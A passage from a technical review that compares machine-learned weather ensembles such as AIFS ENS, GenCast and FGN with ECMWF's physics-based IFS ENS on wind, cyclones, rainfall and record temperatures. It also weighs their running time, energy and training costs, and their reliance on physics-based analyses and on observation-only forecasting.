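After correction, both ensembles beat the forecast based on past measurements up to day 11. Correction also removed most of the original 4% gap between them, which was therefore mostly systematic local error. IFS ENS was significantly better only up to day 4 and again on day 15, while AIFS ENS was slightly but not significantly ahead from day 5 to day 12. A wind farm with its own measurements would lose almost no skill by using AIFS ENS from day 5 onwards. For a place without measurements, IFS ENS is the better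 choice. The evidence covers 79 days of one autumn.

Lang and colleagues had earlier found the opposite. From February to September 2024, AIFS-CRPS forecast 10 m wind significantly better than IFS ENS at stations in the tropics and the northern hemisphere. Kocsis and Baran point to the different dates and stations as an explanation. The November 2024 upgrade to IFS ENS is another likely cause, since it improved the ensemble's 10 m wind forecasts by more than the gap they measured.

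ECMWF's advisory committee also said in October 2025 that AIFS forecast 10 m wind better than IFS, especially over Europe and flat terrain. It did not say whether this applied to the AIFS ensemble, AIFS Single or both. The lead may come from AIFS Single, because a smooth forecast avoids the double penalty for misplaced strong winds.

### Tropical cyclones

Learned ensembles are better at forecasting where a cyclone will go. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared 49 members each of FGN, operational GenCast and the 9 km IFS ENS on 2025 storms that reached hurricane strength. The forecasts started about 12 hours before the first wind report for each storm. At each lead time, the study turned the members' storm positions into a smooth probability density map and recorded the density at the observed position.

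FGN gave the observed position a higher density than IFS ENS did for about 90% of the 41 storms with enough data, and GenCast did so for 78%. The logarithm of FGN's density was higher by 0.93 on average, so its density was typically about 2.5 times that of IFS ENS. In a separate test on 106 storms from 2021 to 2023, GenCast beat IFS ENS for 68% of storms, with a density about 1.2 times as high. The two tests used different storms and versions of GenCast, but IFS ENS did worse in both despite its finer grid. Polichtchouk and colleagues found a similar advantage for AIFS ENS, whose track forecasts were as accurate as those IFS ENS made 12 to 36 hours later.

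The 2025 test may favour the learned ensembles because it includes only storms that really formed, and only members that develop the storm count towards its density map. On average, 79% of FGN's members developed the storm, compared with 66% for IFS ENS. An ensemble that produces too many cyclones would look good on this measure, and Chalumeau and colleagues say that a proper check would need periods without storms. They also mention the TCBench benchmark, in which the US physics-based ensemble GEFS forecast tracks better than the learned ensembles tested. TCBench used other models and seasons, so the two rankings can't be compared directly.

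Learned ensembles make cyclones too weak. AIFS ENS underestimated the maximum wind by 23 to 30 knots (12 to 15 m/s) beyond the first 12 hours, and the physics-based IFS ENS by 10 to 15 knots. The spread of AIFS ENS was also much smaller than its error, so its members tended to cluster around a storm that was too weak. FGN and GenCast also underestimated the winds in 2025, although their developers had fine-tuned them on operational analyses. Their storms were about as strong as those in ERA5, which underestimates the winds in cyclones.

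Even when forecast storms are weak, their winds and central pressures can be consistent with each other. Stronger winds go with lower central pressure, and the rank correlation between the two was −0.83 in FGN, −0.84 in GenCast and −0.88 in the operational analysis. FGN reproduced this relationship even though its training scored wind and pressure separately.

The hybrid ensemble combined the strengths of both kinds of model, gaining 12 to 24 hours of lead time in track forecasts between days 3 and 6 while keeping the intensity of IFS ENS.

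### Rainfall and the size of the grid

For rainfall, Haiden and Chevallier report that learned forecasts are about 10% better than physics-based ones in the medium range, a gain of half a day to a day of lead time. The advantage varies by region. In tests by Polichtchouk and colleagues, AIFS ENS beat even the hybrid in the tropics and the southern hemisphere, but the hybrid did better over Europe at longer lead times.

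For heavy rain, however, every ensemble predicted fewer heavy falls five days ahead than northern-hemisphere stations measured, and AIFS ENS predicted the fewest. This is compatible with the average scores, which mostly reflect ordinary days.

Part of the shortfall comes from the grid. Suppose a storm drops 50 mm of rain on one 9 km box and 5 mm on each of the eight around it. A 27 km box covering all nine averages 10 mm, so a model with that grid cannot show the 50 mm even if its forecast is perfect. Averaging also lowers the strongest winds, and AIFS ENS forecast speeds above 15 to 20 m/s much too rarely. A station measures at a single point, so even a 9 km model will miss some of the highest values.

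The grid used for scoring can hide this weakness. Cheon scored all variables on a 1.5-degree grid, and Polichtchouk and colleagues used the same grid for scores against analyses. At the equator, one box of that grid covers about 340 boxes of 9 km, so the scores test patterns hundreds of kilometres across, and IFS ENS gains nothing from getting finer detail right. This hardly matters for 500 hPa height, which is a smooth field, but it matters a lot for rain and surface wind.

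### Record-breaking heat, cold and wind

*Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts* (Tandon, 2026) describes a study of record-breaking weather that Zhang and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in April 2026. They took every heat, cold and wind event of 2018 and 2020 that broke a record set between 1979 and 2017. For 2020 alone there were about 160,000 heat records, 33,000 cold records and 53,000 wind records. They compared three learned models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast. Over all weather in 2020, two of the learned models had smaller errors than HRES, but HRES did better than all three on heat records, and the results for cold and wind were similar. The learned forecasts were generally too cool in record heat and too warm in record cold.

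All four are single forecasts. Wessel and colleagues object that a network trained on squared error forecasts the average of the possible outcomes, while HRES is one possible outcome, so the comparison confuses the type of forecast with its quality. The objection is sound as far as ensembles are concerned, since the study says nothing about them. But averaging alone does not explain why HRES won. If $m$ is the true average of the possible outcomes, $\sigma^2$ their variance, and $x$ a random draw from them, then for any outcome $y$

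$$E\left[(x-y)^2\right] = (m-y)^2 + \sigma^2$$

The draw has a larger expected error than the average for any $y$, including a record. A network that forecast the true average should therefore have beaten a run like HRES on records too, if both had the same information. Either HRES had more information, for instance from its 9 km grid, or the networks' forecasts were closer to ordinary weather than the true average was.

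*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) gives some support to the second explanation. It scores single forecasts after an idealised statistical correction, which can fix excessive caution but cannot add missing information, so the scores measure how much information the forecasts contain. In most cases, the learned models had more potential than HRES to predict record events. The evidence is weaker for versions of the learned models that start from ECMWF's operational analyses. GraphCast still generally beat HRES, but its fine-tuning data included the test year, and Pangu-Weather beat HRES mainly for low pressure and strong wind.

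The direct evidence on ensembles comes from the test by Wessel and colleagues on the heat of 2022. They also corrected IFS ENS with a version of EMOS, fitted to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The truth here is the operational analysis:

| | IFS ENS | Corrected IFS ENS | GenCast | FGN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRPS for all temperatures at 72 hours, relative to IFS ENS | – | 14% better | 17% better | 25% better |
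| Brier score for heat records at 72 hours, relative to IFS ENS | – | 14% better | 21% better | 24% better |
| Observed records for each one forecast, at 72 hours | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Records hotter than every member, 12 to 120 hours ahead | 39–45% | 9–16% | 11–21% | 9–17% |

IFS ENS forecasts records far too rarely. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than all 50 members had forecast, both 36 and 12 hours ahead. Correction brought most records within the range of the ensemble, but the corrected ensemble forecast records too often. FGN and GenCast came close to the right frequency without any correction. At stations, the learned ensembles again missed fewer records, 50 to 52% compared with 62 to 63% for IFS ENS. These percentages are high partly because they include only cases in which a record occurred, and even a reliable ensemble would miss some of those.

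The first row also shows that a simple correction to the physics-based ensemble removes more than half of FGN's lead for temperature. FGN's CRPS was about 13% better than the corrected ensemble's, and GenCast's was only about 3% better. The networks therefore learn, among other things, to correct the physics-based model's local errors.

The test covers one year and one variable, does not include cold or wind records, and predates improvements to IFS ENS. The best available evidence on cold and wind extremes is the comparison of AIFS ENS with the 9 km ensemble, which examined how often extreme values occur in forecasts five days ahead. AIFS ENS matched the observed frequency of extreme cold best and did worst for strong wind. The finding that physics-based models are better at extremes therefore does not hold for temperature when ensembles are compared, but it still holds for wind.

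### Two to six weeks ahead

ECMWF began experimental real-time forecasts with AIFS-SUBS, a version of AIFS ENS for the sub-seasonal range, in December 2026. Unlike the 15-day model, it takes 24-hour steps on a grid of about one degree. The longer step cuts the number of steps to week 6 from about 240 to 42, which limits the build-up of errors. AIFS-SUBS also has more levels in the stratosphere (Schloer, Tietsche and colleagues, 2026, *AIFS-SUBS*).

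Testing at this range is difficult because skill depends on events that happen only a few times a year. Schloer and colleagues kept the years 2007 to 2011 out of training and ran ten-member forecasts from five dates in each month. They compared weekly averages with those of the physics-based sub-seasonal ensemble (Cycle 49r1), using ERA5 as the truth. They measured each forecast as a departure from its own model's usual values, so a constant bias did not affect the score.

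The two were about equal overall in weeks 2 to 6. In the tropics, AIFS-SUBS was better for most variables in the first two weeks, but notably worse for temperature and the 500 hPa height in weeks 5 and 6. Its biases were smaller, but the skill scores do not reflect this advantage. The test covered only five years, while researchers in this field typically use about twenty.

AIFS-SUBS improved most clearly on the physics-based ensemble for the Madden–Julian Oscillation, a band of cloud and rain that moves slowly eastwards around the tropics and influences weather elsewhere. It forecast the cloud part of the oscillation skilfully (with a correlation above 0.5) for eight days longer, and did as well or better on the full index, which includes winds. ECMWF's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) reports that the model's real-time forecasts of rainfall about four weeks ahead have been close to those of IFS since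 July 2025.

The AI Weather Quest, a competition that ECMWF launched in 2025, tests such models on weather that has not yet happened, so they cannot have been trained on the outcomes. A version of AIFS-SUBS trained only on ERA5 took part from mid-August 2025 to mid-February 2026 and scored slightly higher than IFS at weeks 3 and 4, averaged over the variables.

Other entries did better. According to *Advancing Subseasonal Forecasting with Machine Learning* (2026), a system called MicroDuet came first for every variable and lead time in the September to November 2025 season. It beat bias-corrected physics-based forecasts from six national and international centres, a combination of all six, three of ECMWF's learned models and 34 other teams. MicroDuet averages two systems, one of which, judging by its name (PBC-ECMWF), builds on ECMWF's forecasts. Its lead was largest for rainfall. Each centre's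 corrected rainfall forecasts were worse than predicting the long-term average, so a learned model can match a physics-based one on rainfall at that range and still be of little use.

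## What a learned ensemble costs, and what the comparison leaves out

A learned ensemble takes a few hours on one chip to produce a forecast that takes IFS ENS 4,896 processor-hours, and it uses roughly a thousandth of the energy. The energy saving is smaller when training is included, but it remains. However, most learned ensembles run on a coarser grid than IFS ENS, and they start from analyses made partly with a physics-based model.

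### Running times

Networks run fastest on chips that do thousands of calculations at once. These are either graphics processors (GPUs), such as NVIDIA's A40, A100 and H100, or Google's TPUs. According to Alexe and colleagues, AIFS-Diffusion produces a 15-day member in about 2.5 minutes on one A100. Cheon produced all 51 members of Sonny-ENS in 69 seconds on one A40, a chip about half as fast as an A100.

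Cheon also lists the time that other models take for 60 forecast steps. Sixty steps cover 15 days for a model with six-hour steps, such as FGN, but 30 days for GenCast and 60 days for ArchesWeatherGen. This table converts all the times to 15 days:

| Ensemble | Grid | Chip | Time per member | Chip-hours for 51 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonny-ENS | 1.5° | A40 | 1.4 seconds | 0.02 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | 1.5° | A100 | about 50 seconds | 0.7 |
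| AIFS-Diffusion | 1° | A100 | 2.5 minutes | 2.1 |
| FGN | 0.25° | TPU v5p | about 1 minute | 0.9 |
| AIFS-CRPS | 0.25° | A100 | about 4 minutes | 3.4 |
| GenCast | 0.25° | TPU v5 | about 8 minutes | 6.8 |

ECMWF's operational AIFS ENS should take about as long to run as AIFS-CRPS, its research version. The single-forecast AIFS, which makes the same number of passes through a similar network, takes about 2.5 minutes to produce a ten-day forecast, according to *A Checklist to assess the energy and carbon impacts of ML/AI applications* (Dainelli, Mozaffari and colleagues, 2026). At that rate, a 15-day forecast would take nearly 4 minutes.

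Diffusion is slower relative to AIFS-CRPS than the table suggests, because AIFS-Diffusion runs on a grid with about one-thirteenth as many points. If its running time rises in proportion to the number of points, a quarter-degree version would take about 34 minutes per member, eight times as long as AIFS-CRPS. That is roughly what one would expect, since it makes at least ten times as many passes.

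A single A100 would need 3.4 hours to run the 51 members of AIFS-CRPS, longer than IFS ENS takes on its thousands of processors. The members are independent, so 51 chips could run them in 4 minutes. ECMWF says AIFS ENS produces forecasts over 10 times faster than the physics-based system, which is plausible only if many chips share the work.

Some learned ensembles need more computing time. HRRRCast, a regional diffusion model on a NOAA research computer, runs 18 members of 48 hours each, four times a day. *Towards operational data-driven regional weather forecasting* (2026) gives a running time of 1 hour 56 minutes for each run on three H100s, or about 10 chip-minutes per member per forecast day. AIFS-CRPS needs about 16 seconds for the same unit on a slower chip. At its current speed, HRRRCast would take nearly two days on three H100s to run 51 members for 15 days.

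### The energy of one ensemble run

Colfescu, Bracco and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Aware Earth System Science*, looked for measurements of the energy that learned weather models use to make forecasts and found none. Estimates therefore multiply running time by the power that the manufacturer specifies for the chip. NVIDIA rates the server version of the A100 at 400 W. AMD rates the 64-core processors of the generation that ECMWF uses at 200 to 280 W, and this table takes the highest value:

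| | IFS ENS | AIFS-Diffusion | AIFS-CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | 9 km | 111 km | about 30 km |
| Computing for 51 members | 4,896 processor-hours | 2.1 chip-hours | 3.4 chip-hours |
| Rated power | 280 W | 400 W | 400 W |
| Energy | 1,371 kWh | 0.85 kWh | 1.36 kWh |
| IFS ENS uses this many times as much | – | 1,600 | 1,000 |

ECMWF says that AIFS ENS cuts energy consumption by a factor of about 1,000. ECMWF does not show its calculation, but the last column gives the same result.

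The estimate for IFS ENS agrees with two other sources. Hadade measured 1.0 to 1.8 MWh for 51 members on two supercomputers. Colfescu and colleagues also cite 46 minutes for one 15-day run on 64 nodes with 128 cores each. That comes to 98 processor-hours, compared with the 96 used here. Writing the output added 6 minutes.

The figures for the learned models are less certain. A GPU's power rating doesn't include the host computer, memory and cooling it needs. If these doubled the energy, IFS ENS would use 500 times as much as AIFS-CRPS instead of 1,000 times as much. However, the chip may draw less than its rated power. Colfescu and colleagues assume it draws 70% of the rating, and estimate that a 50-member GenCast forecast uses 0.30 kWh to day 5, or 0.9 kWh for 15 days. Google has not published a power rating for the TPU v5, so they used the previous generation's rating. These uncertainties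 could change the result by a factor of about two, but are unlikely to change it by a factor of ten.

### Why NOAA reports a much smaller saving

Wang and colleagues report that AIGEFS needs about 9% of the computing of NOAA's physics-based ensemble, GEFS. That is a reduction by a factor of about 11, compared with ECMWF's factor of 1,000. Most of the difference between the two factors comes from the physics-based ensembles, because IFS ENS has a 9 km grid and GEFS has a coarser one of about 25 km.

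The computing that a physics-based model needs is inversely proportional to the cube of its grid spacing. If IFS ENS ran on the 31 km grid of AIFS ENS instead of its own 9 km grid, it would need about (31/9)³ = 41 times less computing, or about 33 kWh per run. AIFS ENS would then use about 25 times less energy than IFS ENS, instead of 1,000 times less. The factor of 25 is already close to NOAA's factor of 11.

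NOAA's figures show the same effect. Its single learned forecast, AIGFS, needs 0.3% of the computing of the physics-based GFS, a factor of 333. But the GFS has a 13 km grid, which takes (25/13)³ ≈ 7 times as much computing as a 25 km grid, and it has about twice as many levels as GEFS. Adjusting for both reduces the factor to about 23.

The hardware and the method of counting could explain the rest. NOAA does not say which chips it used or whether "computing resources" includes writing the output, which takes a learned model about as long as a physics-based one. CBS News quotes NOAA as saying that a 16-day AIGFS forecast takes about 40 minutes. GraphCast, the network from which NOAA made AIGFS, takes less than a minute for ten days on one TPU, so NOAA probably runs AIGFS on ordinary processors, where networks are much slower, or counts a lot of other work in the 40 minutes. AIGFS also needs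 333 times less computing than the GFS but is only four times faster, so it must run on far fewer processors.

HGEFS pools the members of GEFS and AIGEFS, so it requires running both. It has twice as many members as GEFS alone and takes about 9% more computing.

With the adjustment for grid size, a physics-based ensemble on AIFS-Diffusion's 111 km grid would need (111/9)³, or about 1,900, times less computing than IFS ENS. It would use about 0.7 kWh, slightly less than AIFS-Diffusion. The cube rule is rough over so wide a range, but it suggests that a diffusion model saves little or no energy compared with a physics-based model on the same grid. However, a physics-based model loses skill as its grid gets coarser, whereas Alexe and colleagues report that AIFS-Diffusion, after fine-tuning, was competitive with the 9 km ensemble for upper-air scores. Much of the saving from learned ensembles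 therefore comes from needing fewer grid points for the same skill.

### Training budgets

Developers also have to train the network before it can make any forecasts. Cheon compares the training of seven ensembles and converts the chips to a common unit, the work of one A100 in a day:

| Ensemble | Grid | Training | In A100-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonny-ENS | 1.5° | 2.7 A40-days | 1.4 |
| ArchesWeatherGen | 1.5° | 45 V100-days | 22.5 |
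| U-Cast | 1.5° | 11.8 H200-days | 29.5 |
| GenCast | 0.25° | 160 TPU-days | 480 |
| FGN | 0.25° | 490 TPU-days | 1,470 |
| AIFS-CRPS | 0.25° | 896 H100-days | 1,792 |
| NeuralGCM's ensemble | 1.4° | 1,280 TPU-days | 3,840 |

The conversion to A100-days is least certain for TPUs. Cheon follows earlier papers in counting a TPU v5e, the type used for NeuralGCM, as three A100s. But the manufacturers list peak 16-bit speeds of 197 trillion operations a second for the TPU v5e and 312 trillion for the A100. By that measure, NeuralGCM's ensemble took about 800 A100-days, which would be less than AIFS-CRPS took.

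Chip-days also depend on how well the software uses the chip. Dainelli and colleagues cite measurements on an H100 in which Aurora reached 37% of the chip's peak speed and GraphCast only 1%. In two other models, the chips spent most of their time waiting for data. A high chip-day count can result from slow software as well as from a network that needs a lot of computation.

Part of the gap between Sonny-ENS and the quarter-degree models comes from grid size, since a quarter-degree grid has 36 times as many points as a 1.5-degree one. Sonny-ENS also saves computation by training mostly on single forecasts. That first stage took 40 GPU-hours, the CRPS stage took 13, and the multi-step stage took 12 for all three networks.

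The extra computing modestly improves the usual scores. In 2020, GenCast's CRPS was 2.8% lower than Sonny-ENS's when both started from ERA5, and in 2022 FGN's was 6.3% lower. A smaller version of Sonny-ENS, trained for only 1.3 A40-days, still beat the 18 km IFS ENS by 2.8% in 2022. These scores are computed on a 1.5-degree grid, so they don't measure the finer detail that the extra computing made possible.

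Training a model by diffusion takes about as much compute as training it on a probabilistic score. In ECMWF's tests on a one-degree grid, Alexe and colleagues found that AIFS-Diffusion needed many more weight updates, but AIFS-CRPS had to run several ensemble members for each update.

### When training pays for itself

The energy spent on training AIFS-CRPS follows from the same kind of estimate. NVIDIA rates the server version of the H100 at 700 W, so 896 H100-days come to

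$$896 \times 24\ \text{h} \times 0.7\ \text{kW} \approx 15{,}000\ \text{kWh}$$

Each 51-member run saves the difference between the energy of IFS ENS and that of the learned ensemble. The number of runs after which training has paid for itself is

$$N = \frac{E_{\text{train}}}{E_{\text{IFS}}-E_{\text{learned}}} = \frac{15{,}000}{1{,}371-1.4} \approx 11$$

With two 15-day runs a day, that takes less than a week.

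The 896 H100-days probably cover only the final training run. Dainelli and colleagues cite a survey of twelve leading weather and climate models, in which the developers of three gave no training figure and the rest gave only the final run, leaving out the many versions that developers train and discard. At OpenAI, which develops language models, final runs made up 9.6% of research computing in 2024, and at two smaller developers 12.3% and 22.6%. Nobody has published such a share for weather models. If the final run of AIFS-CRPS were a tenth of the total, the savings from using the model would offset its training after 110 forecast runs, or about eight weeks.

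The table shows a year's energy for two 15-day runs a day:

| | Energy in a year | IFS ENS uses this many times as much |
|---|---|---|
| IFS ENS | 1,000 MWh | – |
| Learned ensemble, forecasts only | 1 MWh | 1,000 |
| Forecasts and final training run | 16 MWh | 62 |
| Forecasts and ten times the final training run | 152 MWh | 7 |

Training a learned ensemble takes far more energy than running its forecasts for a year. When the comparison includes training, the ensemble's energy advantage over a physics-based one depends more on how much training the developers did than on how fast the network runs.

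Rieutord, Mignon and colleagues (2026) made this comparison for seven learned models in *Energy and carbon footprint considerations for data-driven weather forecasting models*. They estimated that the learned models would use 21 to 1,273 times less energy over one year than the physics-based model, with training included. This range, which includes the figure of 62, is wide partly because the energy used for training differs so much among the seven models. Their estimate relies on training and running times from the literature, so it also leaves out the energy used to train discarded versions. They limit their conclusion to low-resolution forecasts.

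Whether a network saves energy overall depends on how often a centre runs it, as well as on how much energy its training used. Colfescu and colleagues estimate that training Pangu-Weather's four networks took about 62,000 kWh, assuming the chips drew 70% of their rated power. On the same assumption, a 15-day IFS member uses about 19 kWh, so training used as much energy as 3,300 members. A centre that replaced four single IFS forecasts a day with the network would need more than two years to recover that energy, while one that replaced two 51-member ensembles a day would need about a month.

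Larsson and colleagues cite an estimate that training FourCastNet, an early network that produces single forecasts, used about as much energy as one ten-day physics-based ensemble forecast with 50 members.

Training is a recurring expense because centres retrain their networks. According to the National Weather Service's *Service Change Notice 26-68* (2026), NOAA upgraded AIGFS on 27 July 2026 after fine-tuning it on four years of analyses and on forecasts of up to 72 hours. Fine-tuning takes much less computing than training from scratch. Dainelli and colleagues describe a project that adapted GraphCast to Canada's operational analyses in 37 GPU-days, whereas the original training took 32 TPUs four weeks, or 896 TPU-days. The Canadian project could adapt GraphCast because Google DeepMind had published its weights.

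These break-even times assume that the learned ensemble replaces the physics-based one. ECMWF instead runs AIFS ENS alongside IFS ENS, which has increased the energy it uses for forecasting. A national weather service without a supercomputer can save more, since it can run a learned ensemble without first paying for a physics-based one.

A centre may also use the saving to run more members, as Larsson and colleagues point out. At 4 minutes per member, about 51,000 members of AIFS-CRPS would use as much energy as one IFS ENS run. An ensemble of 7,424 members, the size of the huge ensembles described earlier, would use 14% of the energy of IFS ENS. The larger ensemble would be useful for rare events, but it would need about 145 times as much energy and storage as one with 51 members.

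### What learned ensembles take from physics-based models

The comparison so far covers only the forecast and part of the training, not the analyses from which the forecasts start. AIFS ENS and AIGEFS use the initial states of IFS ENS and GEFS, and ECMWF and NOAA have to run their physics-based models to produce those states.

Leaving out the energy used to make the starting states is fair when comparing only the forecast step, because IFS ENS needs the same states, but it exaggerates the saving for the whole chain. For illustration, suppose the 51 physics-based forecasts take 1 unit of energy and making the starting states takes half a unit. The physics-based chain then takes 1.5 units and the learned one 0.501, so the saving is a factor of three instead of 1,000. Reducing the network's energy use further cannot raise that factor above three.

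A user who downloads the analysis does not bear this cost. *Forecast-in-a-Box* (Carton de Wiart, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes a forecasting package that runs Bris, a high-resolution learned model from the Norwegian weather service. Its only outside input is ECMWF's analysis. ECMWF has to produce that analysis several times a day, and the package would stop working without it.

Some learned models also need physics-based output while they run. HRRRCast covers only a region, so it needs data on the weather arriving at its edges, which it takes from NOAA's physics-based global forecast. The developers also use this forecast to make the members differ. After the first 12 hours, they shift its timing by a different amount for each member, and they increase the shift by an hour in every 12-hour block.

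Training also depends on physics-based models, because ERA5 comes from one. The training budgets above leave out the computing that ECMWF used to produce ERA5. Attributing all of it to learned models would be wrong, since climate researchers and many others also use ERA5. Colfescu and colleagues suggest dividing shared computing of this kind among all the applications that benefit. They also note that physics-based models need one-off tuning and development, which the energy estimates for IFS ENS leave out.

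### A smaller product

The learned ensembles produce less detailed forecasts than the physics-based IFS ENS. Each IFS ENS state contains on the order of a billion numbers, compared with about 87 million for GenCast and about 2.4 million for Sonny-ENS. GenCast and Sonny-ENS produce a state only every 12 hours, and AIFS ENS every six. A wind farm operator who needs to know the hour a front will arrive has to use another model or interpolate.

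When ECMWF introduced AIFS ENS, it said the physics-based ensemble remained indispensable for high-resolution fields and for processes linking the atmosphere with the ocean and land. Version 2 of AIFS ENS has since added ocean waves and snow cover. In its *Newsletter No. 187* (2026), ECMWF describes its objective as combining the two approaches rather than replacing physics-based modelling.

Missing levels can also affect the forecast itself. Disturbances in the stratospheric winds over the pole sometimes spread downward over several weeks and change the weather at the surface. *Comparing AI and NWP operational forecasts for the energy sector* (Finney, 2026) asks whether ECMWF's learned ensembles lost skill in the winter of 2025/26 because they did not represent the upper stratosphere. The 10 hPa level in version 2 should represent the stratosphere better. Each extra variable or level also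 makes the network's task larger, so learned models will lose some of their computational advantage as they catch up with what IFS ENS provides.

### Forecasting from observations alone

A learned model could avoid the analysis by forecasting directly from observations. ECMWF has been developing such a model, AI-DOP (Direct Observation Prediction), and began running a prototype in real time in 2026. ECMWF's *From observations to forecasts* (3 November 2026) describes how the model works.

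AI-DOP is a version of AIFS that ECMWF trained only on gridded observations, without ERA5 or any other analysis. ECMWF's existing system for collecting observations delivers them every ten minutes, and a program converts them to the network's input format. The network processes the last 30 hours of observations in five six-hour windows, building up an internal description of the weather. It then forecasts from that description and outputs a map of what the instruments would measure.

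The observations include microwave and infrared satellite measurements, winds at the sea surface, navigation-satellite signals bent by the atmosphere, and reports from weather stations, ships, buoys, balloons and aircraft. These are only some of the observations ECMWF's assimilation uses. ECMWF runs two versions every day, one with a grid of about 100 km and one with a grid of about 30 km, the same as AIFS.

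The main practical gain is speed. AI-DOP produces a forecast within minutes of the latest observations, and ECMWF says that nothing fundamental prevents hourly or even half-hourly updates. By contrast, users get the first data from the 00 UTC run of IFS ENS at 06:40. AI-DOP also doesn't need a physics-based model to run before the forecast can start, so the computation for that run no longer sets a minimum for the whole chain.

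Earlier experiments with AI-DOP on past cases produced skilful medium-range forecasts, but real-time use is harder. Instruments fail, data arrive late, and satellites enter and leave service, so the model must handle gaps that were absent from its carefully prepared test data. AI-DOP also starts from only the last 30 hours of observations, whereas the background in 4D-Var carries information from weeks of earlier observations into each new analysis. This may give AI-DOP a less accurate estimate of the current weather in regions with few observations.

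An ensemble trained on measurements would need a new treatment of uncertainty, because measurements have errors of their own. Suppose the real uncertainty of a temperature forecast is 1 degree and the thermometers have an independent error of 0.5 degrees. A network trained on a probabilistic score would learn a spread of √(1² + 0.5²) = 1.12 degrees, which is right for predicting the next thermometer reading but 12% too large for predicting the air temperature.
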